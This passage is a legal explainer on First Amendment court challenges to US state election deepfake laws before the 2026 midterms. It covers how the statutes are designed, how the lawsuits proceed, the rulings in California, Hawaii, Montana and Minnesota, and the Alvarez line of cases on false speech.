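# Free-speech court challenges to US state election deepfake laws before the 2026 midterms

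## What do state election deepfake laws forbid, and how are they challenged in court?

State election deepfake laws regulate realistic images, audio and video, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) or other digital tools, that falsely show a candidate or other election figure saying or doing something. Each state writes its own definition. Congress has set no national standard, as Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) noted, so what a campaign or a comedian may publish depends on the state. Since 2024, satirists, a political committee, a state legislator and social media companies have sued to block several of these laws. Most argue that the laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

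One of the earliest suits grew out of a parody. On 25 July 2024 Kamala Harris, then vice president and the likely Democratic presidential nominee, released her first campaign advertisement. A day later Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber who posts as "Mr Reagan", released his own version. Swenson (2024), in *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris*, reported that Kohls kept many of the real visuals and the "Harris for President" branding, added some authentic old clips of Harris, and replaced the narration with an AI imitation of her voice. The voice calls Harris a "diversity hire" and says she is the candidate because Joe Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate".

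Kohls said on both YouTube and X that the video was a parody, and the YouTube copy also carried a notice that the content was altered or synthetic, according to ABC10. Elon Musk, the owner of X, then reposted it with the caption "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. He did not mention parody, and viewers had to click through to Kohls's post to find the disclosure. By the following Monday the repost had more than 123 million views. Musk posted a clarification late on Sunday, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*.

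Swenson asked two people whether anybody would have believed the video, and they disagreed. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, thought that most people would not believe the voice was Harris's own, though he found that it made the video more powerful. Rob Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was certain that most viewers would not assume the video was a joke. Many of the statutes depend on what a reasonable viewer would believe, so the answer can decide whether a video is legal.

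California Governor Gavin Newsom responded on X by vowing to ban such content. On 17 September 2024 he signed three bills, and Kohls sued over two of them the same day, according to Nguyễn's *2 of California's 3 new deepfake laws are being challenged in court* (2024). The governor's office replied that satire remained legal as long as the video itself disclosed the use of AI. But Kohls's lawyers say on their case page, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, that the required disclaimer was too large to fit on his videos. The video's accuracy was not in dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California granted Kohls an injunction, but even its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) describes his videos as containing "demonstrably false information".

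### How many laws there are, and three ways to write one

Thirty-one states had enacted election deepfake laws as of 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, according to an opinion piece published that day, Powers Gardner and Cleland's *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (2026). The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association that tracks state bills, had counted the same number in June. In August, Axios reported from NCSL data that only 29 laws were in effect, because courts had permanently blocked those of California and Hawaii.

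California and Texas passed the first state election deepfake laws in 2019, and most of the others date from 2024 or later. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* recorded an increase from 21 states with such laws to 28 in the first half of 2025.

The laws come in three designs: bans, labelling rules, and removal duties on platforms.

A ban makes it illegal to publish certain election deepfakes, even with a warning. NCSL lists Maryland, Minnesota and Texas as states with bans, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* adds Oregon. California's AB 2839, one of the two laws Kohls challenged, was also a ban. It prohibited knowingly distributing certain deceptive election content and allowed satire only with a label.

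A labelling rule allows a deepfake but requires a disclosure. This is by far the most common design, used by 28 states on NCSL's count. California's AB 2355, the September 2024 bill that Kohls did not challenge, requires political committees to state "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", as worded in WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*. The label concerns how the ad was made, so a labelled ad may still contain false accusations. Some states require more than a visible notice. Colorado, for example, also requires the file's metadata to record the disclosure, the tool used, and the date and time of creation.

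Bans and labelling rules can overlap. Some states write the rule as a prohibition but make the label an affirmative defence, so a speaker accused of breaking the law avoids liability by proving that the label was there. A satirist who thinks a label ruins the joke will experience such a law as a ban.

Removal duties fall on the website rather than the speaker. California's AB 2655, the other law in Kohls's suit, required large online platforms to block materially deceptive election content during set periods around an election, label certain other content as fake, and give residents a way to report posts. Candidates, officials and prosecutors could sue a platform that failed to comply. Most states instead exempt platforms. Laws that impose removal duties also face challenges under Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that bars treating online platforms as the publisher of what their users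 post.

Some states also give people a property-like right in their own face and voice, which a candidate can use against an AI imitation. The law firm Wiley Rein lists Montana and Virginia as examples in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most of these rights protect everyone, not only candidates, and the lawsuits over election deepfakes have not challenged them.

### Where the statutes differ

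The Kansas Press Association article opens with the example of a fabricated video in which a candidate admits to taking a bribe. Suppose the candidate is running for a state senate. In Louisiana, the maker could publish the video in a campaign ad if it carried a clear warning about AI. In Maryland, a warning would not make the video lawful, but a prosecutor would have to prove a good deal about the maker's purpose and about harm to voters. In Texas, whether the video is lawful depends first on timing. If the candidate were running for Congress instead, Louisiana's labelling rule would not apply, because it excludes candidates for federal office.

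State laws differ largely in how they define the content they cover. Some labelling rules apply to any AI-made or AI-altered content in a political ad, while others apply only to content that would probably deceive a reasonable person or that shows something that never happened. California and Hawaii used the phrase "materially deceptive" for media that a reasonable person would wrongly take as authentic. Powers Gardner and Cleland think that any definition based on the technology will fail, because liars can avoid a narrow one by switching tools and a broad one will cover ordinary photo editing. That objection is fair for a statute that mentions only AI, but weaker for Maryland's, which also covers "other digital tools" and applies a test of whether the result looks or sounds genuine. Definitions also determine who or what the fake must depict. AB 2839 covered election workers and voting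 machines as well as candidates.

Most laws that apply only around elections cover the 90 days beforehand, according to MultiState. Texas's law covers 30 days, while Colorado's starts 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election. AB 2839 applied for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after it. Minnesota's law applies during the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and during the voting period before an election. Maryland's ban applies all year.

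The mental-state requirement, meaning what a speaker must know or intend to be liable, probably matters most to people who only share material. Texas requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, according to a Wyoming Legislature (2024) survey of other states' laws. Maryland requires that the person act knowingly or recklessly and with a purpose such as influencing a vote. AB 2839 required malice, which in this area of law means roughly that the speaker knew the material was false or did not care. Some states require less and penalise a distributor who should have known that the content was fake. Under that rule, someone who passes on the bribery video in the honest belief that it is real could be liable, though they would be safe under a rule that requires knowledge.

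Some laws require harm as a separate element. Louisiana's criminal penalties for a missing label apply to violators who damage a candidate's reputation or deceive voters. Maryland's law requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. It does not define "harm", and misleading people about a candidate does not automatically count.

Most states exempt satire and parody in some form, often by defining the banned content to exclude videos that no reasonable person would believe. This protects obvious fakes better than convincing ones, such as Kohls's imitation of Harris. News organisations are usually exempt too, but often only if broadcasters tell the audience when they suspect a clip is AI-generated.

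Penalties range from small fines to prison. A violation in Texas is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $4,000, up to a year in jail, or both. The maximum fine and prison term are $2,000 and two years in Louisiana, and $5,000 and five years in Maryland. In most states the depicted candidate can also sue whoever paid for the ad and ask a court to order its removal. California let anyone sue over a deepfake, so satirists faced many more potential plaintiffs. Maryland leaves enforcement entirely to the state.

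Ilana Beller, who tracks these laws for Public Citizen and supports them, told Nguyễn that a court could take several days to order a takedown, by which time the damage might be done. She put more weight on the laws' deterrent effect. The challengers object to that effect because a law that deters liars can also deter comedians.

### How a lawsuit proceeds

The challengers sued before being prosecuted and asked a federal judge to forbid enforcement, which lawyers call a pre-enforcement challenge. A speaker could instead break the law and raise the Constitution as a defence if prosecuted, but few want to run that risk, and an acquittal after the election comes too late for the speech to affect the vote. Challengers name officials as defendants, usually the state attorney general, because states have immunity from most suits in federal court. *Kohls v. Bonta*, for example, names Rob Bonta,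 California's attorney general.

To sue, a plaintiff must have standing, which means showing a real or imminent injury that the law causes and a ruling could remedy. Before any prosecution, courts ask whether the plaintiff intends to say something the statute arguably forbids and faces a credible threat of enforcement. A political committee in Montana could point to complaints from three candidates about its flyers and a letter from a state commissioner saying he was investigating, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. X Corp., the company behind X, has had more trouble establishing standing in Minnesota. A judge ruled on 2 December 2025 that the company lacked standing for its Section 230 claim, FindLaw reported. The state has since asked the court to dismiss X's amended challenge, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution,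 according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

Because lawsuits can take years and elections are often only months away, plaintiffs usually start by seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocks enforcement while the case goes on. The judge considers four things: whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether the plaintiff would suffer irreparable harm without the order, which side would suffer more from a wrong decision, and where the public interest lies. In free-speech cases, the first factor tends to decide the other three. Courts can rule quickly. Kohls sued on 17 September 2024, asked for an injunction the next day, and won one against most of AB 2839 on 2 October, about a month before the presidential election. The Montana committee, represented by lawyers from the same institute as Kohls, filed Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's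 *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) on 17 July 2026 and won its injunction on 16 September.

A preliminary injunction reflects a judge's prediction about who will win, so it is weak evidence of whether a law is constitutional. A refusal to grant one is even weaker evidence, because a judge can refuse for reasons unrelated to the Constitution. The state may then keep enforcing a law that no court has yet held valid.

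Judges often issue the final ruling without a trial. If the two sides do not dispute any fact that matters, the judge can decide the legal question from the written filings, in what is called summary judgment. Speech cases suit this well because everyone can watch the video and read the statute. If the challenger wins, the judge normally issues a permanent injunction. In California, the judge issued permanent injunctions against AB 2655 on 20 August 2025 and AB 2839 on 29 August.

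The losing side can appeal to a regional federal court of appeals and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case. California filed an appeal on 19 September 2025. A published ruling by a court of appeals binds every federal trial court in its region, whereas a trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges. California, Hawaii and Montana are in the Ninth Circuit, and Minnesota is in the Eighth. An appeal can also delay related cases. In July 2025 the judge in X's Minnesota suit paused the company's constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit had dealt with an earlier challenge to the same law, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

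The effect of a plaintiff's victory depends on what the plaintiff asked for. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff argues that the law is invalid in general. In a free-speech case, that normally means showing that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial relative to its legitimate ones. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff contests only the law's use against particular speech or a particular speaker, and a win leaves the law in force for everyone else. In the AB 2655 case, the judge declared the law invalid only as applied to X Corp. and the video platform Rumble, and barred the state from enforcing it against those two companies.

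### The constitutional terms

The First Amendment mentions only Congress, but courts apply it to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, so complaints against state deepfake laws usually cite both.

If a town limits the size of all billboards, the law applies regardless of what they say. If it limits only billboards about elections, the law is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its subject or message. Allowing billboards that praise the mayor but forbidding those that criticise her is viewpoint discrimination, which courts treat as the worst form of content-based regulation. An election deepfake law may also be viewpoint discrimination if it punishes fakes that make a candidate look bad but not fakes that make the candidate look good.

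Content-based laws generally face strict scrutiny. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more speech than its purpose requires. For example, a town might ban election billboards everywhere because they distract drivers at one dangerous junction. Road safety may well be a compelling interest, but the law fails on tailoring because it covers miles of harmless road and the town could have cleared just the junction. The argument over election deepfakes is also mostly about tailoring, particularly whether counterspeech (denials, fact-checks and other answers) would achieve the state's purpose without a ban. Whether a realistic falsehood gets this full protection depends on older Supreme Court cases about lies.

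A law is void for vagueness if people cannot tell what it forbids, or if officials can enforce it arbitrarily. For example, a ban on "tasteless" billboards would lead cautious businesses to take down anything doubtful and would let inspectors single out businesses they disliked. Labelling rules also raise the problem of compelled speech, because the state makes speakers say something they would rather leave out.

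Section 230 is an ordinary federal statute that overrides conflicting state laws, so a platform can win on Section 230 without the judge ruling on free speech.

### The challenged laws

Courts have ruled in challenges to five statutes in four states, including Minnesota's, which has drawn two suits. *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026) describes Montana's SB 25 as a labelling rule. NCSL classifies Hawaii's SB 2687 the same way, and by 15 June 2026 Public Citizen's *Tracker* listed it as struck down. An appeals court let Minnesota's ban stay in place during a lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

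| State | Statute | Design | Court | Latest ruling and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | AB 2839 | Ban, with a label required for satire | US District Court, Eastern District of California | Permanent injunction, 29 August 2025 | Ballotpedia |
| California | AB 2655 | Removal duty on platforms | Same court; appeal to the Ninth Circuit | Permanent injunction for X Corp. and Rumble, 20 August 2025 | Ballotpedia |
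| Hawaii | SB 2687 | Labelling rule | US District Court, District of Hawaii | Permanent injunction, by June 2026 | Axios; Public Citizen |
| Montana | SB 25 | Labelling rule | US District Court, District of Montana | Preliminary injunction for the plaintiffs only, 16 September 2026 | AI Challenge Watch |
| Minnesota (Kohls and state representative Mary Franson) | Section 609.771 | Ban | Eighth Circuit | Refusal of a preliminary injunction upheld, 9 February 2026 | Bloomberg Law |
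| Minnesota (X Corp.) | Section 609.771 | Ban | US District Court, District of Minnesota | No standing for the Section 230 claim, 2 December 2025; amended challenge pending in September 2026 | FindLaw; Law360 |

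## Does the First Amendment protect a false but realistic depiction of a candidate?

If the First Amendment does not cover election deepfakes, a state can ban them much as it bans fraud, without having to pass strict scrutiny. Otherwise the state has to pass that test, which states rarely do. Both sides therefore argue at length about what a deepfake most resembles.

California set out the states' position in September 2024, when it defended AB 2839 against Kohls. Bonta, Binsacca and colleagues (2024), in *Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, argued that the law covered fakes distributed with malice and likely to do a specific harm, not misinformation in general. They compared a fake that damages a candidate's reputation to defamation, and a fake that makes people doubt an honest election result to fraud. Their opening example looks more like impersonation. In January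 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. The call appeared to come from a number belonging to a former chair of the state party.

The challengers say that deepfakes are false political speech, which the First Amendment protects like other political speech. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, in its brief for the Montana committee, added that the Supreme Court has accepted only one reason for restricting political speech, preventing corruption. California had already answered in 2024 that this statement comes from a case about campaign money, and that the Court has also upheld a ban on campaigning near polling places to protect voters. California seems to be right. Even the appeals judges who ruled against laws on campaign lies mostly accepted or assumed that a state has a compelling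 interest in fair elections.

### United States v. Alvarez

Both sides start from a 2012 Supreme Court decision on the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made it a federal crime to claim a military decoration falsely, with up to a year in prison if the decoration was the Medal of Honor. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a water district board in California, falsely told a public meeting that he was a retired marine who held the Congressional Medal of Honor. He pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal. Six of the nine justices found the Act unconstitutional, but they did not agree on why in their opinions, which FindLaw reproduces.

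Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four of the six. He began with the rule that government may restrict speech because of its content only in a few categories that courts have long left unprotected, such as incitement, defamation, fraud and true threats. False statements in general are not among them. The government cited earlier decisions in which the Court had called false statements valueless. Kennedy replied that those decisions all concerned defamation, fraud or some other "legally cognizable harm", meaning one the law already recognises, such as an invasion of privacy. Falsity had been relevant in those cases but not enough by itself to make the speech unprotected.

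The government also pointed out that Congress can punish lies to federal officials, perjury, and pretending to be a federal officer. Kennedy left those laws in place, but said they protect the work of courts and government agencies and so do not show that Congress can punish any lie told to anyone. He declined to create a new unprotected category for lies because that would require evidence of a long tradition of banning them. But he accepted that government may punish false claims made to commit fraud or to obtain money or something else of value, such as a job.

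Because the Act restricted protected speech, Kennedy applied the "most exacting scrutiny", which later courts have treated as strict scrutiny. The government had not shown that lies like Alvarez's lowered public respect for the medal. Counterspeech had also worked. People ridiculed Alvarez online once the lie came out, and a fellow board member called for his resignation.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, reached the same result but applied intermediate scrutiny, a test that is easier for a government to meet. He weighed the damage the Act did to free speech against what it achieved, and asked whether a narrower law could achieve the same thing. Breyer thought this test suitable because the Act dealt with easily verifiable facts. Laws against false statements about history, religion or the social sciences would often call for the stricter test.

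Breyer conceded that many laws punish lies, but he distinguished them from the Stolen Valor Act. Fraud typically requires a false statement that matters, a victim who relied on it and an actual injury. Defamation law covers statements that tend to harm someone's reputation. Laws against impersonating officials typically concern acts as well as words, and may require proof that the impostor deceived someone into acting differently. Trademark law usually requires likely confusion among customers. Each of these laws has some feature that confines it to lies likely to do specific harm, whereas the Stolen Valor Act had no such limit and would have covered even a boast in a bar.

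Breyer wrote that lies in politics are more likely to change what people do, for example by winning the liar votes. But prosecuting them is also more dangerous, since a prosecution could itself change the result of an election. A law on political lies might therefore have to be much narrower. Breyer mentioned two lower-court decisions that had upheld narrow laws, though he did not endorse them. One applied trademark law to a political organisation, and the other upheld a ban on campaign material that falsely says a candidate already holds the office.

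The three dissenters, led by Justice Samuel Alito, would have upheld the Act. They thought that such lies have no value and that punishing them deters no valuable speech.

A lie does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false, but government can punish lies that cause certain harms. Neither Kennedy nor Breyer had to decide whether losing votes is one of those harms, and California's argument works only if it is. Bonta and colleagues relied on *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld parts of an Idaho law against lying to obtain a farm's records, or to get a job there to injure the business. They argued that a fake that hurts a candidate's chances also does tangible harm, and mainly cited a decision allowing candidates to sue over election rules that put them at a disadvantage.

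That seems a weak basis for punishing speech. The farmer loses records that belong to him, but a candidate has no right to anybody's vote, and voters often turn against candidates for bad reasons. A deceived voter has a better claim to have lost something, but then the comparison is with fraud.

### Laws against campaign lies

Many states banned campaign lies in any medium long before deepfakes existed. These laws have done badly in the appeals courts since *Alvarez*.

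In *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al* (2014), two groups that opposed school-funding measures challenged a Minnesota law that penalized knowingly or recklessly false campaign material about ballot questions. Almost anyone could file a complaint, an administrative panel could impose a penalty of up to $5,000, and a county attorney could then prosecute. Judge Beam of the Eighth Circuit held that *Alvarez* did not settle which test to use, because the Stolen Valor Act did not regulate political speech. Other Supreme Court decisions already required strict scrutiny for laws that did.

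Minnesota's county attorneys had no evidence that lies about ballot measures were a serious problem. They appealed to common sense and argued that the secret ballot makes the effect of a lie hard to measure. Beam was not persuaded. He also thought the law encouraged the kind of abuse it was supposed to prevent, since a campaign could use a well-timed complaint to tie up its opponents. Minnesota's side asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the Court declined on 23 March 2015, according to SCOTUSblog's *Arneson v. 281 Care Committee*. That left the ruling standing, but a refusal to hear a case is not a decision on whether the ruling was correct.

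Ohio's law was closer to a deepfake law because it protected candidates. In 2010 the anti-abortion group Susan B. Anthony List accused Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the state elections commission, and a panel found probable cause that the group had broken the law. The Sixth Circuit had upheld Ohio's prohibition in 1991, reasoning that the Constitution does not protect knowing lies. In *Susan List, et al v. Steven Driehaus, et al* (2016), Chief Judge Cole held that this reasoning was no longer valid after *Alvarez*.

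Cole noted that Ohio's law went well beyond defamation and fraud. It covered any false statement about a candidate intended to affect the election, even a lie about the candidate's shoe size. He agreed that fair elections were a compelling interest, but found the law badly tailored. The commission could not screen out frivolous complaints before a hearing, and a final decision might come only after the election. A preliminary finding could damage a campaign that had told the truth, and a billboard company could be liable for a customer's message. Some of these are drafting faults that a deepfake law can avoid. AB 2839, for example, did not cover trivial alterations. But Cole also cited decisions from Massachusetts and Washington State against similar laws, so the problem was not limited to Ohio.

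North Carolina had a law against "derogatory reports" about candidates, which sounds much more like ordinary defamation law. The Fourth Circuit ruled against it in *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023), following *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). Under *R.A.V.*, the power to ban a whole category of speech does not necessarily let a government ban only part of that category because of its message. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute cited *Grimmett* against Montana's law, which covers fakes meant to injure a candidate's reputation but allows flattering ones. If the institute is right, a state could not save a law that singles out defamation of politicians just by showing that deepfakes are defamatory.

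### Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison

States seemed to have a stronger case for banning lies about how to vote than lies about candidates. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), a case about political clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court wrote in footnote 4 that it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages "intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". Even the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute used the footnote to contrast the two kinds of lies. It cited the law professor Eugene Volokh, who thinks narrow bans on lies about election procedures might pose fewer problems.

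On 20 August 2026 the Eighth Circuit ruled on a Minnesota law of this kind. The law makes it a crime, within 60 days of an election, to spread information that the speaker knows to be materially false and intends to use to stop someone else from voting. Prosecutors can bring charges, and both prosecutors and anyone the speech injures can sue for damages and a penalty of up to $1,000 or ask a court to stop the speech in advance.

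The Minnesota Voters Alliance, the same group as in *Mansky*, wants to tell people that felons cannot vote until they have finished their sentence, including any supervised release. A state statute lets them vote as soon as they leave prison, but the Alliance thinks the state constitution overrides it. According to Minnesota's appeal brief, *MVA v Ellison Ellison Brief*, the trial judge thought the group was in no danger, because people who believe what they say are not knowingly lying. But Anoka County had filed a counterclaim accusing the Alliance of breaking the law. Writing for a three-judge panel in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Keith M. Ellison*, Judge Stras (2026) held that the counterclaim was enough to give the group standing.

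The state and the county argued that the First Amendment protects opinions about who *should* be able to vote, but not false statements about who *can*, because the law on who can vote is certain and anyone can look it up. Stras replied that anyone could also find out whether Alvarez had a medal, and his lie was still protected. Stras added that the line between fact and opinion was hard to draw here because each side could point to a real legal text.

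The state also compared its law to a fraud law. Stras rejected the comparison because fraud requires reliance, meaning that the victim acts on the lie and is harmed as a result. Minnesota's law applied to anyone who knowingly spread a falsehood intending to keep someone from voting, even if nobody believed it and everybody voted. In his view, fraud falls outside the First Amendment because of the harm that reliance produces.

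That left the argument that losing the chance to vote is a harm the law recognizes. The Eighth Circuit had earlier upheld a ban on getting into farms under false pretences, because trespass is an ancient legal wrong. Stras agreed that misleading voters can do serious harm. But he held that protection depends on whether the law has traditionally treated that kind of speech as unprotected, not on how serious the harm is, or else *Alvarez* would have come out the other way. He found no such tradition for lies about voting.

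He read the *Mansky* footnote in the same way. In his view, a state "may" prohibit misleading messages about voting only when the ban otherwise satisfies the First Amendment, for instance because the speech is fraud, so the footnote gives states no additional power. The Supreme Court may have meant more when it said it had no doubt that states may ban such messages. But it was making a side remark in a case about clothing, so neither reading is certain.

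Anoka County asked for intermediate scrutiny, relying on Breyer's opinion in *Alvarez*. When no opinion has a majority, lower courts are supposed to follow the one that supports the result on the narrowest ground, and the county thought that was Breyer's. Stras replied that neither Breyer's opinion nor the plurality's is a narrower version of the other, so neither is binding alone, and that *281 Care Committee* requires strict scrutiny for false political speech anyway. He added in a footnote that strict scrutiny would apply even if Breyer's opinion did control. This goes further than Breyer, who said that a law on political lies might need significant narrowing and left open whether two such laws were valid.

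Minnesota's law then failed the tailoring requirement. The state has contact details for every felon under supervision, so it could call, text or email them about their rights instead. The law also let private opponents sue. It was lopsided too, because it would have let the Alliance advertise that 16-year-olds can vote while barring it from advertising that felons cannot. Stras treated court orders blocking speech in advance as a separate First Amendment violation. A court could issue one with only a "reasonable basis" for expecting someone to break the law, and the election might be over before anyone reviewed the order.

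The panel ordered a preliminary injunction for the Alliance and its members. It rejected their claim that the law was too vague and did not decide whether the ban on false information is invalid for everyone. It also left the law's separate bans on intimidation and interference to the trial judge.

Parts of this carry over poorly to deepfakes. The Alliance was making a sincere legal argument, whereas the maker of a cloned voice knows that the candidate never said the words. Nor does a state have a list of everyone who saw a video. But the reasoning about reliance and tradition does not depend on those facts, and it makes both the fraud comparison and the appeal to "tangible harm" harder to use in the Eighth Circuit. (Minnesota's own deepfake law, which the same court had left in place six months earlier, raises further issues.)

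### How good are the comparisons?

Fraud is probably the weakest of the three for a typical election deepfake. A voter who believes a fake and switches candidates has relied on it, but because the ballot is secret, the only way to prove the switch is to ask the voter. A deepfake law that required proof of reliance would be very hard to enforce, and one that did not would face Stras's objection. The Biden robocall fits fraud better because it was intended to keep voters at home, and a voter can show that they stayed home.

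Defamation law covers many deepfakes. If someone knowingly fabricates a video of a candidate taking a bribe, the candidate has a strong defamation claim, and *Alvarez* left such claims intact. But deepfake laws usually cover more than defamation. AB 2839 also applied to fakes likely to harm a candidate's "electoral prospects", and a candidate can lose votes over a fabricated remark that isn't disgraceful, such as support for a higher petrol tax. When a fake is defamatory, challengers can argue that the state already has a law against it.

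Impersonation is the closest everyday comparison, but the existing law is narrow. Kennedy treated the federal impersonation statute as protecting the reputation of government service, which does not help a candidate who has never held office. The trademark decision that Breyer mentioned may be more useful to states, because trademark law deals with confusion about who is behind a message, and a convincing voice clone causes that confusion.

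The Volokh Conspiracy's *Alvarez Brief, Part II.C* reproduces Volokh's proposal to the Supreme Court in *Alvarez*, which would have made all this easier for states. It suggested one broad exception for false statements about other people, and another for using deceit to make people act as they otherwise would not, or attempting to. Either would cover a large share of election deepfakes, and the second would avoid the reliance problem because an attempt would be enough. Kennedy's opinion did not adopt either exception.

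### Fabricated evidence

None of these comparisons quite captures what people find alarming about deepfakes. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe fabricates evidence that she did it, while a written accusation only claims that she did.

After the October 2024 injunction against AB 2839, Robert Weissman argued in Public Citizen's *California Court Decision Misses the Mark on the Threat of Political Deepfakes* that the fundamental problem with deepfakes is that they show candidates saying or doing things they never said or did, not simply that they make false claims. A candidate who responds with counterspeech has to ask people not to believe their own eyes and ears.

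Kennedy feared a government that decides what is true, and the laws in Ohio and Minnesota did require officials to judge contested claims, such as whether the Affordable Care Act funded abortion. The states' deepfake laws have the further advantage of raising a much simpler question, whether a candidate spoke certain words on a certain day, which a court can settle without taking a position on any policy.

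Representative Cochran, a Montana legislator, replied that a deepfake is not qualitatively different from a real photograph published with a false story, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute adopted his view. It is true that people have always been able to fake evidence, but that does little to show that faking evidence is harmless. The comparison does create a legal problem for the states. If a miscaptioned photograph deceives voters as effectively as a deepfake, a law that covers only deepfakes leaves much of the problem unaddressed, and judges count that against the law.

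A second reply is that forged letters are far older than AI, and under Kennedy's test a state would need to show a long tradition of banning forged political evidence in itself, not just as defamation or fraud. Showing that the new forgeries are more convincing would not be enough.

I think this second reply succeeds against the claim that deepfakes are unprotected, at least under current case law. Weissman's argument is stronger against the courts' confidence in counterspeech. If denials fail against realistic fakes, a state has a reason for a deepfake law that it did not have for a law against false flyers, even under strict scrutiny. Showing that denials fail requires evidence about how voters respond to fakes and corrections.

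### The same lie in three forms

Suppose a candidate for governor has never mentioned rural hospitals, and an opponent wants voters to think she promised donors she would close them.

The opponent could print a flyer falsely claiming that the candidate promised to close hospitals. After *281 Care Committee* and *Susan B. Anthony List*, a state in those circuits would struggle to punish the flyer just because it is a campaign lie. The candidate could sue for defamation, but she might lose because closing hospitals is unpopular but not obviously disgraceful. A deepfake law would not apply to the flyer because it contains only text.

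The opponent could instead hire an actor to imitate the candidate. If the result is plainly a comedy sketch, nobody is claiming that she made the promise. Kennedy assumed that even the Stolen Valor Act would not apply to a theatrical performance. But if the actor is convincing and the opponent releases the audio as a leaked recording, listeners have false evidence of what she said, even though no AI was involved. AB 2839 covered only media that someone had "digitally created or modified", so it might well not have covered this recording.

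Finally, he could clone her voice and release the same "leak" as a recording. The lie is no more false than it was on the flyer, and her defamation claim has the same weakness. There is still no way to prove which voters changed their minds. However, she could have answered the flyer easily by asking where the quotation came from, whereas the recording appears to be the source. A deepfake law would normally apply here, and its supporters have this case in mind.

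If realism justifies the law, a fake leak performed by an actor is as bad as one made with a clone of the candidate, and a clone in an obvious parody is as innocent as a comedy sketch. By the time of the Montana brief in July 2026, federal trial judges had considered laws against political deepfakes in California and Hawaii. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, they treated the speech as protected in both cases, then asked whether the state could have addressed the deception less restrictively.

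## Why did a federal court strike down California's ban on deceptive election content?

California's AB 2839 was the first election deepfake law to face a full strict-scrutiny analysis in federal court. Judge John A. Mendez blocked nearly all of it on 2 October 2024, fifteen days after Governor Newsom signed it, and ruled against the whole statute on 29 August 2025. He accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in dealing with them. But he thought the law punished far too much speech and that the state had not shown milder measures would fail.

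### What AB 2839 prohibited

According to the summary at the head of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024), existing state law already covered deceptive media about a candidate in the 60 days before an election, allowed such media with a label, and let the depicted candidate sue. AB 2839 went further on every point. Legislators passed it as an urgency measure, so it took effect the day Newsom signed it, seven weeks before the presidential election.

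The ban applied to anyone who knowingly and with malice distributed an "advertisement or other election communication" containing materially deceptive content. An advertisement was a communication paid for or authorised to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure. "Election communication" covered almost any other public message about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the counting of votes. An unpaid joke on X therefore counted, even though the bill's title mentions only advertisements.

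Materially deceptive content had to look authentic to a reasonable person and be digitally created or modified on purpose. The definition excluded minor edits, such as changing a picture's brightness or removing background noise. It did not require AI, so content made with ordinary editing software could also be illegal.

The content also had to depict one of four subjects and be "reasonably likely" to do a particular kind of harm.

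| Subject of the false depiction | Harm that had to be reasonably likely | When the ban applied |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate for office in California, including for president or vice president | Harm to the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate | 120 days before an election |
| An elected official, in connection with an election | The same harm, or falsely undermining confidence in a result | 120 days before an election |
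| An elections official, in connection with an election | Falsely undermining confidence in a result | 120 days before an election to 60 days after |
| A voting machine, ballot, voting site or other election equipment | Falsely undermining confidence in a result | 120 days before an election to 60 days after |

The enacted text does not apply the 60-day window after an election to elected officials, although both the state's brief and Mendez's 2024 order describe it that way. Because the windows were counted from "any election in California", the June primary and November general election alone would have kept the candidate ban in force for about eight months of 2026. The ban on fakes of elections officials and voting machines would have run continuously from early February 2026 to early January 2027.

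The malice requirement protected people who shared a fake by honest mistake, but not satirists, who always know that the candidate never said the words.

Satirists and candidates who published fakes of themselves were exempt only if they labelled the content as manipulated. On video, the label had to be at least as large as any other text and stay on screen throughout. News organisations could show a fake if they made clear that it was not genuine. Online platforms were exempt from liability.

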